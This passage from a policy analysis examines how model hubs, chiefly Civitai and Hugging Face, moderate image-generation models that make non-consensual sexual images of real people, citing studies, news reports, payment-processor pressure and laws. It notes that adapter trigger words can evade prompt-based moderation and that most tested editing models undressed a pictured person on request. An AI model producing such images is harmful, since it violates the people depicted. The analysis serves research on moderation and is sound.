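Wei and colleagues don't explain the last group, which is the largest. The study's counts suggest that missing prompts aren't the reason, even though 44% of images have none. If 37.05% of all NSFW images had flagged prompts, there would be about 730,000 such images based on the tags, or about 500,000 if Civitai labelled 49% of images NSFW. Both are higher than the 404,330 prompts the tool flagged. The 41.91% therefore probably covers only images with a published prompt, and nobody knows whether it holds for the others.

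The loose tags are a more likely explanation, because a harmless prompt can easily produce a picture that counts as "sexy attire". Another explanation is that many adapters have a trigger, a word or phrase that activates what the adapter has learned. Wang and colleagues found triggers listed for 77% of the harmful models they collected, and many of the triggers had little connection in meaning to the model's purpose. A tool that reads only the prompt could miss such triggers.

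A model without the flag may also be able to make explicit images. Wang and colleagues gave 34 harmful prompts, on sex, violence and other subjects, to 170 of their harmful models and to 18 general-purpose models that developers had built them on. Another AI model rated the pictures for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The general-purpose models averaged 3.07, and the harmful models averaged 3.42 on prompts in the area each specialised in. A hub that wanted to remove every model capable of explicit images would probably have to delete most of its checkpoints.

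Wei and colleagues also compared Civitai's prompts with those from Midjourney and the Stable Diffusion Discord server:

| NSFW score | Civitai | Midjourney | Stable Diffusion Discord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, all prompts | 0.045 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean, all prompts | 0.286 | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| Median, flagged prompts | 0.841 | 0.844 | 0.775 |
| Mean, flagged prompts | 0.816 | 0.815 | 0.771 |

Civitai's average score was about 40 times Midjourney's, but the flagged prompts on the two sites scored almost the same. The paper reports a significant difference between the flagged prompts' scores, though the two distributions were never more than 2.3 percentage points apart. Civitai users wrote explicit prompts much more often than Midjourney users, but there is little sign that their explicit prompts were more extreme.

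These results don't show that Midjourney's users were less interested in explicit images. Both comparison services ran on their operators' servers, where the operators could block requests, and people may write differently when others can see their prompts.

### Where a hub can act

Removing models of real people targets abuse more precisely than removing models flagged as NSFW. A checkpoint's training data may include thousands of pictures of a film star but probably very few of a private person, so copying a little-known face usually requires an adapter trained on that person's photographs. This is an inference from how the models work, since nobody has measured how many abusive images such removals prevent. The hub would also lose models made for satire or with the person's agreement.

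A hub can check prompts only when people generate images on its own site. Even there, the study's figures suggest that the moderation tool would miss more than half of the NSFW images from unflagged models. A narrower rule might work better. The hub's generator records which adapters a user has loaded, so it could refuse explicit prompts and check the generated images whenever a loaded adapter depicts a real person.

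Moderation also depends heavily on who runs the image generator. OctoML processed requests for Civitai, and 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* describes how users began to see requests "Blocked by OctoML". Civitai told users it was looking for another provider to handle the requests OctoML no longer accepted.

Posted images are easier to check. According to Gorwa and Veale's *Moderating model marketplaces* (2024), by late 2023 Civitai ran every upload through Amazon's image-recognition software. It also promised that a human moderator would review new images from any model marked as depicting a real person or a minor. The 149,227 images from real-person models in the 2024 study average roughly 380 a day, which a small team could manage. But the review depended on uploaders marking their models honestly, and people who intend abuse have good reason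 not to.

Software that detects nudity can't tell whether the person is real. Bouchaud and Faddoul, in *Automated Detection of NCII Capability*, argue that a check for non-consensual imagery must also establish that the output still depicts the person in the original photograph. This is feasible for tools that edit a photograph, but a picture made with an adapter has no original to compare it with, so a hub would need another reference, such as the adapter's preview images.

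Moderators could remove many models at once by acting against accounts, since a small number of people upload most of the real-person models. Gorwa and Veale found that Civitai was hesitant to do this and tended to delete models and images rather than ban the users who posted them. The grounds for a ban would have to be narrow, because 95% of people who had posted at least three images had at least one with an NSFW tag.

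Wei and colleagues suggest building moderation tools that analyse creators' positions in the follower network, but they didn't build or test one. Their network results are weak, so such a tool would probably be bad at finding abuse. It would draw attention to popular artists, while someone making pictures of a classmate may have no followers. Past violations are much better evidence for deciding whom to suspect, but follower counts could still help moderators decide which suspicious uploads to check first, because a model from a prominent account will reach more people.

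### Why models are harder to moderate than posts

Gorwa and Veale argue that models are hard to govern because they both contain content and work as tools. A model can sometimes reproduce its training material. If anyone can easily get an illegal picture out of a model, hosting the model is much like hosting a compressed copy of the picture. The law is less clear when a model combines what it has learned into something new, as an adapter does when it puts a real face into an invented scene.

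Gorwa and Veale describe three ways a moderator could judge a model as a tool: by what the developer intended, by how people have misused it, or by what it could be used for. They compare these to the legal standards of intent, knowledge and strict liability.

A model's intended use is the easiest basis for moderation because moderators can read the title and description. But on Civitai, relying on the NSFW flag would miss the models used to make most explicit images. Judging models by their potential use would catch almost every checkpoint. Actual misuse is the fairest basis for a decision, but the evidence is usually outside the hub, such as in a school or a private chat.

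Gorwa and Veale propose "evidence packs", standard forms that would tell people who report a model what information the hub needs. The pack for an adapter that generates images of a real person could be short, since that person would only need to show who they are and say that they never consented to it.

The methods hubs already use have clear limits. Login walls and disabled demos put off casual users but have little effect once someone has downloaded the model. Licences that forbid certain uses leave the hub to interpret vague terms, which it may do badly. In 2023, Hugging Face removed a model that imitated Xi Jinping's singing voice, citing a licence that banned political activities. The same clause could justify removing satire of any politician.

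### How Civitai's rules changed

Civitai started with almost no moderation, and its staff said they had copied the terms of service from standard hosting terms. In mid-2023 it banned "mature or suggestive" portrayals of real people and required that their clothing pass a conservative high school dress code. That November it extended its content rules to every image generated on the site, whether or not it was posted. Anyone could still download models of real people and use them off the site.

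Civitai banned paid requests for content depicting real people in August 2024, but it made larger changes when it was at risk of losing its payment services. In April 2025, it banned several kinds of sexual content, as 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reported. It also stopped people from earning money from content depicting real people and made that content harder to find.

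This didn't satisfy the payment company. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported that card payments would stop on 23 May. Civitai then banned all models and images of real people, and told users that the change was "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners". According to 404 Media, Civitai also cited new regulations in the US and Europe. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* describes how another hub, Tensor.Art, restricted pornographic and celebrity models under similar pressure.

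Payment companies were effective but crude regulators. They pushed hubs to restrict pornography in general along with models of real people, and they have power only over hubs that need card payments.

Civitai has since reduced that need by dividing its site. Civitai (2025) announced in October that Civitai Green, its version without explicit content, would become a separate platform that accepts cards. According to *The creator-first Civitai alternative*, a marketing page from the competitor Sogni, the full catalogue and the adult material moved in April 2026 to a ".red" site that takes only cryptocurrency. Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* also mentions the .red site as part of the service. The ban on real people seems to still be in place, since Wang and colleagues' 2026 comparison of hub policies lists Civitai among those that restrict real-person likenesses.

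### What happened after the removals

Many of the banned models soon reappeared on Hugging Face. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found more than 5,000 that users had re-uploaded after Civitai removed them, equal to about 15% of the number of real-person adapters on Civitai in January 2025. The others may have moved to other sites or disappeared, so the ban may still have made a model of a particular person much harder to find.

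Wang and colleagues found 23,947 harmful models, of which 40.76% were copies that hubs had mirrored from one another. They also report that 997 of the 8,318 models on a single hub (11.99%) remained available after removal from their original site. These make up about 4% of the whole collection.

New uploads of such models to Civitai hardly changed, with 451 in April 2025 and 446 in May. Wang and colleagues conclude that the April rules had little effect on uploads, but the numbers aren't enough to tell whether the ban on real people worked, because it came late in May and few of the models in the study depicted real people. Many of the others offered sexualised poses, which Civitai's rules allowed. The monthly counts may also leave out models that Civitai deleted before the team collected its data.

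Wang and colleagues recommend that hubs share identifiers for the models they remove, so that other hubs can find copies. Models of real people would be the easiest place to start, because the hubs' policies already restrict them.

### Tools that need only one photograph

By 2026, people no longer needed an adapter to make a sexual image of someone they knew. In July, Bouchaud and Semenzin published *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), an investigation of Hugging Face Spaces, which are demos that run AI models in a browser. They gave nine leading image-editing models an AI-generated picture of a person and a plain request to undress her, and seven produced the image.

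They also used a language model to read the code of popular Spaces. Only 3% had code to check the output, and none checked the prompt or the uploaded picture. The US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) wrote to Hugging Face's chief executive to ask about the findings, and said that nearly 500 Spaces had been reviewed. The company's policy already banned sexual content made without consent.

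Bouchaud and Semenzin set up image-editing Spaces that recorded people's requests but returned only an error message. In a week they collected 1,081 different requests, of which 73% were sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% were to undress or sexualise the person in the picture, and 6.7% targeted a minor.

The researchers call the 73% a lower bound because they hadn't advertised their Spaces as NSFW. But the figure may be too high for image-editing Spaces in general, since people whose requests fail elsewhere may try one Space after another. The researchers also couldn't tell how many of the people pictured were real.

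Only 3.6% of the requests involved someone recognisable, whereas most of the real-person models on Civitai depicted celebrities. Editing tools weaken the case for focusing on adapters, because a ban on real-person models does not stop someone who has one photograph and an editing model. To moderate these tools, the hub has to check the pictures its own servers produce.

### Which laws apply to models and hubs

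Most law on non-consensual intimate imagery deals with images. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish such images, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The act could apply to a picture in Civitai's gallery, but it doesn't require the site to delete the adapter that produced it. US law otherwise protects hosts from liability for most of what their users upload.

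In England and Wales, it is an offence to share an intimate image of someone without their consent, even if the image only appears to show them. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 also made it an offence to create such an image of an adult or ask someone else to create one. A bounty for an explicit picture of a real woman could therefore be illegal, while the law less clearly covers a bounty for an adapter that reproduces her likeness.

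UK law on child abuse material goes further. Gorwa and Veale point out that it covers data that someone can convert into an indecent image that looks like a photograph of a child, and they think some generative models would meet that definition.

The EU's 2024 directive on violence against women requires member states to criminalise making sexual deepfakes and then releasing them to the public. An amendment to the AI Act matters more for hubs. It would ban systems designed to create non-consensual intimate content, as well as systems without reasonable safeguards against it. The European Parliament approved the amendment on 16 June 2026, and it was due to apply from 2 December. In July it still needed formal adoption by the Council, which represents the member states.

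Stan (2026) argues in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* that a ban aimed at apps will miss the tools on hubs. The ban's wording on safeguards could still apply to a Space, a working service that anyone can use. The ban is harder to apply to an adapter because an adapter can't generate anything without a checkpoint.

It is also unclear how much responsibility the hub would have. In early 2024, Gorwa and Veale found that the AI Act didn't treat hubs as either developers or users of AI. Regulators might be able to class them as distributors, but this would conflict with the EU rule that a host is liable for illegal uploads only if it knows about them and fails to act quickly. Regulators could still use the EU's general product-safety powers to order a hub to take a model down.
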